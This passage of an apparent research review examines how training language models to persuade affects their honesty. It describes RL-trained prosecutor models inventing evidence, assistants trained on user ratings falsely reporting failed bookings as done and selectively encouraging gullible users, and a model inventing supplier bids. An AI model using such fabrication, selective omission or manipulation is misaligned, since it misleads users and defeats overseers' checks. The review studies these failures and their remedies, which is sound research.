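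The reward model also led the open models to make more claims, but only 1.15 more per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing whole strategies and may not apply to single replies, but the reward model was probably also selecting better claims or better presented ones. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the number of claims as a key driver of persuasion and estimate that it explains 44% of the variation between all the conditions they tested, which leaves more than half unexplained.

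A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample, with a correlation of 0.84. Counting scores above 50 as accurate, 81% of the claims passed. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive lowered that share:

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
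|---|---:|---:|
| Picking replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating successful dialogues | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The instruction to use information reduced accuracy more than the reward model did. It lowered the accurate share from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5 in the last experiment. Deliberate training lost about one point of accuracy for each point of persuasion gained, compared with about 3.6 points for the GPT-4o update.

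Combining the methods makes a model more persuasive, but it also leads to more false claims. The team selected the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, training and personal information. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Among people who had initially disagreed, the shift was 26.1 points. The selected conversations contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, or roughly seven false claims. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one false claim.

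The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the team told the larger Llama model to make information up, its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant. That is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the rest of the study too, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the team controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to keep making factual claims runs short of true ones. If so, a developer could penalise false claims and keep most of the persuasive effect, although reinforcement learning may itself encourage a model to fabricate.

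### Persuading someone who reasons perfectly

Someone can change what another person does without lying. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how in 2011, with a theory they called Bayesian persuasion. In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must report the result truthfully.

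Without an investigation the judge would acquit everyone, because 30% falls short of 50%. A perfect investigation would convict the 30 guilty defendants in every hundred. The prosecutor does better with a flawed one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
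| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 | Acquit |

Half of the 60 defendants in the first row are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and knows exactly how the investigation works.

No investigation could lead the judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. Honest evidence that raises her estimate of guilt for some defendants has to lower it for others, so her estimates must still average 30%. If she convicts a share *q* of defendants, each at least 50% likely to be guilty, then 0.5 × *q* can't exceed 0.3, so *q* can't exceed 0.6.

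The investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is also 70. Only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence, despite telling her nothing false and leaving her reasoning intact.

By the same arithmetic, persuasion achieves most with people who are already close to agreeing. The prosecutor could get at most 20% of defendants convicted if 10% were guilty, and at most 90% if 45% were guilty. If more than 50% were guilty, the judge would convict everyone without any persuasion.

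A chatbot has more freedom than the prosecutor, who must choose an investigation before knowing its result and let the judge see how it works. The chatbot can look at all the facts before deciding which to mention, and the user doesn't know what it has left out. The refund assistant could do this when it didn't mention the dropped kettle.

### Training a small model on other models

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), Cheng and You used this theory to train one model, the sender, to persuade another, the receiver. The sender was Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, and it argued for claims taken from collections of human debates. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, then chose one of seven stances from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The sender's reward was the value to it of that stance, minus the expected value if it had said nothing. Cheng and You trained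 the sender by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 cases.

The table shows the average movement on the seven-point scale after three rounds of argument. Cheng and You tried two training algorithms with similar results, and the figures are for PPO. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had no training in the exercise.

| Receiver | 3B model before training | 3B model after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
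|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the practice partner | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

Training nearly doubled the 3B model's effect on its practice partner. It also increased the model's effect on two receivers it hadn't trained with, so the gain wasn't specific to that partner. But the untrained Llama-3.1-8B moved the practice partner by 0.42, slightly more than the trained 3B model did. Cheng and You describe the trained model as comparable to larger ones, which is fair for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 (0.44), but it fell far short of GPT-4o (0.62). When the model could send only one message, training raised its effect on the practice partner from −0.01 to 0.03.

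The choice of receiver mattered far more than the training. Before training, the 3B model moved Mistral-7B six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. People may respond differently from these models, and Cheng and You didn't test the trained model on people. Forty-five participants read transcripts of DeepSeek-R1's conversations and judged whether the receiver had reacted reasonably, but nobody tried to persuade the participants themselves.

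The exercise also lacks the conditions that keep the prosecutor honest. The receiver never learns how the sender decides what to say, and the sender's reward depends only on the receiver's final stance. Cheng and You report that the trained model learned to give more information, but a falsehood would have earned the same reward as an equally convincing fact.

### Untrained models against champion debaters

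Commercial models already persuade well without extra training, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026). This makes the small gains from training them less important. The study included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

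The team gave the human persuaders considerable help. It recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues everyone would argue about, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

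| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | Models' lead over them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching was a human equivalent of persuasion training. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims. In the team's direct comparison, debaters were only 1.0 point more persuasive after coaching than before it, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

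The models' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Listeners also rated the limited models much lower on the strength of their arguments and how much they taught, but only somewhat lower on making listeners feel understood.

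Per word, then, the models argued about as well as the coached debaters. *This House Debates AI* (2026) found a similar result in formal debates, where a language model won 51.2% of its contests against human experts and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters preferred the model's clarity and confidence but scored it about the same as the humans on evidence and convincingness.

The accuracy figures in the *Levers* study already suggest a drawback to volume. Listeners could hardly tell when a partner made false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

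Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Raising money

A final experiment tested whether the advantage extends from opinions to actions. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation about something else, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who did gave more.

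The effect didn't last here either. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later and decided again how much to donate, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable influence. The stakes were also tiny, and people may be much more careful with their own savings than with a pound they have just been given. It is uncertain whether effects like these appear outside paid studies.

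### How much is left for training to add

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used only instructions to make these models persuasive. For the political issues, they told the models to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in the *Levers* study. For the donations, they told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a gift would achieve. They describe no fine-tuning for persuasion and no reward model to pick replies. The models had also been through their developers' usual post-training, and outsiders can't rule out that some of it rewarded persuasion, on purpose or by accident.

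A leading model therefore needs no further training to out-persuade a champion debater in text. If the reward model added the same 0.63 points to these models that it added to the commercial models of 2025, their lead over the debaters would grow from 4.6 points to about 5.2. The training would make a model only modestly more persuasive, so a developer that decided against it would reduce risk only modestly.

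Training could have a larger effect than these experiments found. None of them used reinforcement learning to train a leading model on real people's reactions, and the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that some kinds of post-training can add several points. But there may not be much room for improvement. The most persuasive combinations in the *Levers* study moved people by 15.9 points, and the models in the first two expert experiments averaged 13.9 with only an instruction. This comparison is rough because the debaters had picked issues on which they expected people to be persuadable.

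Training matters more to people who can't use a leading model, or whose purposes its developer would refuse to serve. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a laptop, and the reward model made one as persuasive as a leading commercial system from 2024. The team still relied on OpenAI, whose service it used to fine-tune GPT-4o into the reward model. An open model could presumably replace GPT-4o, but training it would still require thousands of conversations, with a record of how much each one changed the listener's view. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported both studies, doesn't allow researchers to share such transcripts with outsiders, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

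## What does training for persuasion do to a model's honesty?

In the *Levers* study, picking replies with a reward model made the model's claims slightly less accurate. Reinforcement learning could have a larger effect, because it can teach a model to make things up. Wei and colleagues tested this with the Old Bailey game, in which a model playing the prosecutor scores by making a juror more likely to convict.

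### A prosecutor that invents evidence

Surprising claims are easier to check in the game than in an open debate, because they can be compared with the prosecutor's list of evidence without finding out whether they are true. Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. A larger Qwen model played the juror, and it also searched the prosecutor's speeches for unfair tactics and counted the invented claims in them.

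| Against the stubborn juror | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belief shift, Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Belief shift, Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Invented claims per game | about 1 | more than 6 |

The stubborn juror starts out 10% sure of guilt, so a shift of 86 percentage points leaves it 96% sure on average. The strength of the real evidence can hardly have affected that outcome. The prosecutor was under instructions to be honest about what it presented.

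In one case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, which a constable had found under a bed in their lodgings. The trained Qwen3-4B, acting as prosecutor, relied mostly on the real evidence in its first speech. The juror's estimate rose to 45%, with the explanation that there was still no eyewitness or confession. In its second speech, the prosecutor cited two items that were not on the list of evidence. One was a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The other was surveillance video from the public house, which could not have existed because the records of these trials end in 1913.

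The prosecutor apparently responded to what its listener needed, as the refund assistant does when it sends the clerk a photograph. But it had no confession to present, so it made one up.

Wei and colleagues looked for 11 unfair tactics, which they classed as distortive or coercive. Distortive tactics include inventing evidence and misrepresenting real evidence. Coercive tactics include making threats, impersonating an official and telling the juror what probability to adopt. The number of different unfair tactics per game rose by more than 25% with training. Invented claims rose much more, because each tactic counts only once per game, however often the prosecutor uses it.

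### Why inventing evidence paid

Prosecutors invented evidence more often against a juror who was harder to convince. After training against the neutral juror, a prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of games, compared with nearly all games against the stubborn juror. The stubborn juror has instructions to discount circumstantial points and wait for decisive proof, which many of the real cases probably don't contain. The refund assistant would have the same incentive to invent evidence if a clerk rejected all its genuine arguments.

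Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to find out which tactics the reward favoured, adjusting for how convincing each case and each version of the prosecutor was. The tactics associated with the largest belief shifts included inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and dictating the juror's belief, but also some fair ones, such as logical argument. These are correlations, so they don't prove that any tactic moved the juror. But they suggest that honest argument also scored well, and that the reward didn't favour it over dishonest tactics.

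The juror was also unusually easy to deceive. It was told that the prosecutor might leave things out, but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. It couldn't see the list, and it began each case with no memory of the others. By Kamenica and Gentzkow's reasoning, a juror whose estimate of guilt rises from 10% to 96% in case after case should conclude that the speeches are very weak evidence.

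The experiment therefore shows what a model learns when its listener trusts it and can't check its claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness is in much the same position as that listener. The shop clerk is better protected, because she can look up the order and read the terms.

### Lying or mistaken?

Wei and colleagues call an invented claim deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support it and presents it anyway, and hallucination if the model doesn't recognise this. Both mislead the juror equally, but they may need different remedies. Teaching a model to check its facts could prevent hallucination, but a model that already knows a claim is false needs a reason not to make it.

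To tell them apart, the team collected 100 invented claims from each model before training, halfway through and at the end, then asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true. One claim concerned the 1804 trial of Francis Smith, who was accused of murdering Thomas Millwood after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith. The claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night in question, which the evidence didn't establish.

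The team asked about each claim in two ways. The first was a plain question, along with the background and the list of evidence. The second replayed the trial until just before the prosecutor made the claim, then had the judge interrupt and demand a truthful answer for the record.

The models accepted some of the invented claims as true, so part of the problem was hallucination. Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as inventions than earlier ones, but when tested on the same claims, the models got worse at recognising them as training went on. They also made more mistakes in the middle of a trial than when asked the question on its own.

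Answers given in the middle of a trial are hard to interpret, because a model playing the prosecutor that knowingly invents a confession may also vouch for it when the judge asks. This test would record that lie as a hallucination. The plain question gives the model less reason to lie, so a wrong answer to it is better evidence that the model was confused.

A further experiment suggests that confusion about which claims were real wasn't the main problem. While the prosecutor was learning to persuade, the team also trained it to label claims as real or invented. The training examples included reworded real evidence and real evidence with one detail changed, so that the model couldn't rely on length or style. It learned to label claims almost perfectly but kept using unfair tactics about as often as before.

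By the team's definition, presenting a claim that one recognises as invented is deception, so the extra training may have turned some of the model's mistakes into lies. Or the model may not have checked its speeches as it wrote them, even though it could spot an invention when asked. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model will stop making false claims once it can recognise them.

### Habits that spread to other conversations

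The prosecutors also became less honest outside the courtroom. Wei and colleagues tested them in two settings from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house. In the other, a nutritionist persuades a patient to change their habits. Neither model had practised these settings, but both made up substantially more claims after the courtroom training, and Qwen3-8B made up more than twice as many.

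This habit seems to have spread more easily than the bargaining skills in Hua and colleagues' games, which rarely helped a model in a different kind of negotiation. But the new settings closely resemble the courtroom. In all three, the persuader has a short list of facts that the listener can't see, so we can't conclude much from the result about conversations with a different structure.

The prosecutor learned to invent evidence, as one would expect, because doing so raised its score. More surprisingly, the model in Chang and colleagues' experiment argued for conspiracy theories more often after training only on honest arguments. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned the original model on deliberately malicious replies. The table shows how often each version argued for a claim that the user doubted, without being told to persuade.

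| Type of claim | Original model | After honest persuasion | After malicious replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening control over AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The model trained on malicious replies argued for true and harmless claims 6% of the time, down from 91% before training. The model trained on honest persuasion argued for them slightly more often than before. This second model seems to have become readier to argue for any claim, true or false, whereas the malicious one argued more readily for false claims than true ones.

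The 4% for plainly harmful acts includes some alarming replies. When a simulated user condemned kidnapping and torture, the model trained on honest arguments disagreed and suggested that they might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

The paper's abstract also reports that persuasion increased on controversial topics, but the rate there fell from 78% to 77%. The scoring counts only arguments in favour of the listed claim, so the model may have argued against some of these claims more often without affecting the figure. A language model did the scoring, and nobody checked its judgements against human judgements.

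The team also tried to change the model's behaviour without retraining it, by pushing its internal activity towards traits such as sycophancy or persuasiveness while it wrote. This had no consistent effect on how often the model tried to persuade, and only fine-tuning produced the change in these experiments.

### When the score is approval or sales

A developer can create the same incentive without meaning to train persuasion. Chatbot users can often rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and these ratings are free training data. But a rating depends on what the user believes about the reply, so a model can earn a thumbs up by misleading the user.

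Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a flight or similar, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant lower when it mentioned the error. Over several rounds of training, the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. An assistant trained this way might tell a customer that it had filed her refund claim when the shop's form had failed to load.

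Deception can also be selective. In another exercise, users asked a chatbot acting as a therapist about harmful desires, such as a temptation to take drugs, and the gullible ones rewarded it for encouraging those desires. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who sampled its conversations at random would mostly see good behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish this model from the original.

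Williams and colleagues also had their models write out private reasoning before replying. The models nearly always justified a harmful reply as good for the user, even when that meant misreading her situation. The team calls this motivated reasoning, and it isn't clearly either deception or hallucination. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so we can't tell from it whether the models believed their own justifications.

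Competition for customers can have a similar effect, although the evidence is weaker. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, each with a short biography, chose between two versions of every message. The models then learned to imitate the winning versions and, in one form of the training, to predict the audience's comments as well. The table shows the results for that form. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of comparisons with the original.

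| Task and model | Gain, in points | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract reports relative increases, which sound much larger. In it, a 6.3% rise in sales accompanies a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different versions of Llama, and the version that gained 6.3 points had only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. The largest increase, 188.6%, is for Qwen's social media posts. One version of a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when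 the news article reported at least 78.

Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so dishonesty evidently wasn't necessary for success. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches still increased, but election disinformation didn't increase on average.

They also showed people pairs of sales pitches, and the trained Llama's version was preferred in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This shows that training on simulated customers can work on real ones. If 2.6% of pitches were misleading and every one of them won, that would add only about 1.3 points to a win rate of 50%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than false claims. A developer could presumably keep that part of the improvement while training against false claims.

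### Putting a price on unfair tactics

Wei and colleagues tried to do this by charging the prosecutor for each unfair tactic:

reward = belief shift + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of unfair tactics

Suppose one prosecutor invents a confession and tells the juror what to believe, and gets a belief shift of 0.60. Another uses only real evidence and gets 0.30. If both have a format score of 1, their rewards are:

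| Prosecutor | Belief shift | Unfair tactics | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invents and pressures | 0.60 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Uses real evidence | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Without the penalty, training would favour the dishonest prosecutor. With it, training favours the honest one.

But an unfair tactic can still raise the total reward despite the penalty. If an invented confession alone raised the belief shift from 0.30 to 0.70, the reward would be 0.70 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.50, which is still more than 0.40. Any tactic that adds more than 0.3 to the belief shift raises the reward even after the penalty. If the judge notices a tactic only half the time, the average penalty falls to 0.15.

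Like the team's tally, the penalty counts kinds of tactic, so a prosecutor that has already invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without increasing its penalty. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortive ones. Penalizing each invented claim would close this loophole, and the judge already counts those claims.

The penalty covers only tactics listed as unfair. Wei and colleagues class 31 other tactics as legitimate, including appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and information chosen to fit what the listener already believes. Akbulut and colleagues counted appeals to guilt and fear as manipulative. The list of unfair tactics also doesn't include leaving out inconvenient evidence.

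In the same theft case, a prosecutor trained with the penalty used no forged note or video. It went through the real evidence and raised the juror's estimate to 35% and then 82%. But neither of its first two speeches mentioned that Ackerman's wife had carried the bag to her own bed and said she didn't know how it reached the other room. A prosecutor may be entitled to leave that for the defence to raise, and the juror knew it might be hearing only part of the evidence. But a customer taking advice from a chatbot has no defence counsel to bring up what the chatbot leaves out.

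### What the remedies cost

The team compared the penalty with two gentler remedies. In one, they listed the permitted and forbidden tactics in the prosecutor's instructions. In the other, they had the prosecutor first imitate 614 games without unfair tactics, played by either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the change in the number of unfair tactics per game.

| Remedy | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
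|---|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions | Before RL | −6% | −14% |
| Instructions and its own clean games | Before RL | −19% | −27% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Before RL | −45% | −16% |
| Instructions and penalty | After RL | −57% | −55% |
| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's games and penalty | After RL | −72% | −61% |

Instructions and clean games helped at first, but most of the benefit faded once training rewarded only belief shift. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat fairer than the others. If the reward favours unfair tactics, a model that starts out fair will eventually learn them.

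The instructions failed even when the model repeated them in its planning. In its plan for its last speech in an assault case, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would make no false claims. It then told the juror that a threatening letter was dated 1 November 1849 and had been checked against the original estate records. Neither the date nor the check was in the evidence.

The penalty's effect lasted because it changed what the training rewarded, but it made the prosecutors less persuasive. With instructions and the penalty, the belief shift grew by 27% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 76% and 132% after training for belief shift alone. The comparison is approximate because the first pair of figures is measured against a prosecutor with the longer instructions. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's clean games raised the gains to 31% and 49%, probably because the model had seen effective ways to argue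 fairly and didn't have to discover them.

Some of this lost persuasion was unwarranted. The unpenalised prosecutors left the juror nearly certain of guilt in almost every case, which the evidence can't have justified. A fair prosecutor should persuade a stubborn juror less often when its case is weak. To measure how much warranted persuasion the penalty removes, a developer would need to know how much less the fair prosecutor persuades the juror when the evidence is strong. The average belief shift doesn't show this.

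Combining all three remedies gave the small models about the same balance of persuasiveness and fairness as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. It also reduced unfair tactics in the house and nutrition settings, so some of the fairness carried over to other tasks, as the dishonesty had.

Williams and colleagues had less success with remedies for models trained on approval. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the model was trained on them. In the booking exercise, this stopped the assistant from lying, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.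 Penalising the tactics a judge detects may therefore lead a model to use less obvious ones.

### Scoring what the listener ends up believing

The penalty might be harder to evade if it depended on the listener's beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by comparing what the listener believes after each remark with the facts. In their house game, a seller might tell a buyer that a small house with no garage is "quite spacious". Suppose the buyer began by giving even odds on the house being large and on its having a garage, and is now 90% sure that it is large. In simplified form, the measure adds up the buyer's errors:

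0.9 for the size + 0.5 for the garage = 1.4

A seller who was open about both would bring the total close to zero, while one who said nothing would leave it at 1.0. The measure can therefore detect the omission in the refund case, where every statement to the clerk was true but she still believed that nobody had dropped the kettle.

It also distinguishes honest persuasion from deception, which the belief shift can't do. If a seller convinces a doubtful buyer that a house has a garage, and it does, the buyer's belief changes a great deal but moves closer to the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues found that this measure agreed with people's judgements of deception better than the others they tried.

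The eight models they tested were deceptive in about 26% of their turns when given ordinary goals and no instruction to deceive. The team then used reinforcement learning with a reward for avoiding deception, and reports 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. So reinforcement learning, which taught the Old Bailey prosecutors to invent evidence, can also make a model more honest, depending on what it rewards.

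This approach needs a complete list of the relevant facts, which is easy to write for a house with five features but hard for most real conversations. It would also be too strict for an assistant acting on a user's behalf. An assistant buying a bicycle for a user should not reveal her maximum price, even though this leaves the seller with a mistaken idea of what she would pay. A developer would have to decide which facts the other side is entitled to know. Unlike the user's budget, the history of a broken kettle probably qualifies.

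### Would larger models and human listeners give the same result?

The main experiments on honesty used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 14 billion, and Williams and colleagues got their result in one with 27 billion, but leading commercial models are probably much larger and get far more safety training. Size alone doesn't seem to prevent dishonesty, since Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers when its score depended on its profits. But outsiders don't know what rewards it had in training, so this case can't show whether training for persuasion would affect a leading model the way it affected the smaller ones.

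Using a model as the juror could matter more. Wei and colleagues got a similar comparison of the remedies with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a second juror, but both jurors were language models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* reports that models judging arguments give too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotion and new information. Such a juror may be especially swayed by an invented handwriting expert. If so, a prosecutor that practised on people might learn to invent fewer experts and appeal more to fear and pity, which the penalty would not punish.

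Human listeners can also know things that a simulated listener doesn't. El and Zou suggest that real users may recognise a fabrication and reject the message, which would make dishonesty less effective. This protection would be weakest on subjects people know least about, and Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to single out the few users who lack it.

The judge that counted unfair tactics seems fairly reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. However, the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own, which tends to increase agreement. None of the 30 games came from the prosecutors trained only for belief shift, which invented the most, so the figure of six inventions per game is less certain than the general increase.

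The same judge imposed the penalty and measured its success, so a prosecutor could have improved its results by hiding its tactics from it. Two of the four models in the human check had trained with the penalty, which gives some reassurance that this didn't happen on a large scale. Using a different judge for the final test would give stronger reassurance.

The most useful next experiment would let the juror see the evidence or hear from an opposing lawyer. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the juror could do neither. If the juror could read the list, or a defence counsel could point out that nobody had ever seen Gutteridge's note, an invented confession would probably lower the juror's estimate, and the prosecutor would lose its reward. Rewarding only belief shift might then teach a model to be more careful with the truth.

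## Do the good uses of persuasion need a model trained for it?

Training for persuasion made Wei and colleagues' prosecutors less honest, so a developer needs a good reason to do it. Supporters point to useful work such as correcting false beliefs, encouraging healthier habits and raising money for charity. Models can already do some of this well, and nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary commercial models given suitable instructions. This evidence shows that persuasion can be useful, but not that developers need to train a model for it.

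Debate is a stronger argument for training. Two models learn to argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, in the hope that the true answer will be easier to defend.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) reports the best-known benefit. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. They rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, and rated their belief again. The model was given each person's reasons and rating and told to change their mind, but it had no extra training. A control group talked to it about something unrelated.

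Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Two months later, people in the first experiment had hardly gone back to their old beliefs. The effect lasted better than the one Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found for political opinions, although they followed up later. Conspiracy theories may also differ from political issues because evidence can settle whether they are true.

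The effect has limits. Among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only about 6 points more than in the control group. Nearly three-quarters of those who discussed their theory in the first experiment still rated it at 50 or above. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, argues that the psychological needs behind such beliefs remain, and compares conspiracy theories to junk food because they leave those needs unmet.

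Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true and the rest as misleading. In the *Levers* study, only 81% of claims passed fact-checking. One likely reason for the higher accuracy is that people have published rebuttals of popular conspiracy theories for decades, so the model had many true claims to draw on.

In 2026 *Science* warned readers that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the paper's public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The corrected release (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Data from* the study) has 2,044 believers in its main analyses and still gives a reduction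 of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The basic effect therefore seems sound, even if some of the original figures change slightly.

### Informing works as well as persuading

Costello, Pennycook and Rand later tried to find out why the conversations work. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people.

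| Version | Model | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---:|
| Instructions to persuade, as in 2024 | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
| Instructions to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Participant told it is a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| Participant told the AI will try to change their mind | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| Instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
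| Instructions to persuade, as in 2024 | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

The model did just as well when told to inform people rather than persuade them. The comparison is imprecise, and informing could be almost 4 points worse or almost 5 points better. But the result suggests that this benefit doesn't require a model that is trying to persuade anyone, let alone one trained to.

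Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. Without it, the model still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It often asked people to think of those affected by an event, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed evidence, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

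People who changed their minds mostly gave facts and logic as the reason. Conversations also changed beliefs more when they relied more on evidence, but not when they had more rapport or storytelling. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the result of removing the evidence.

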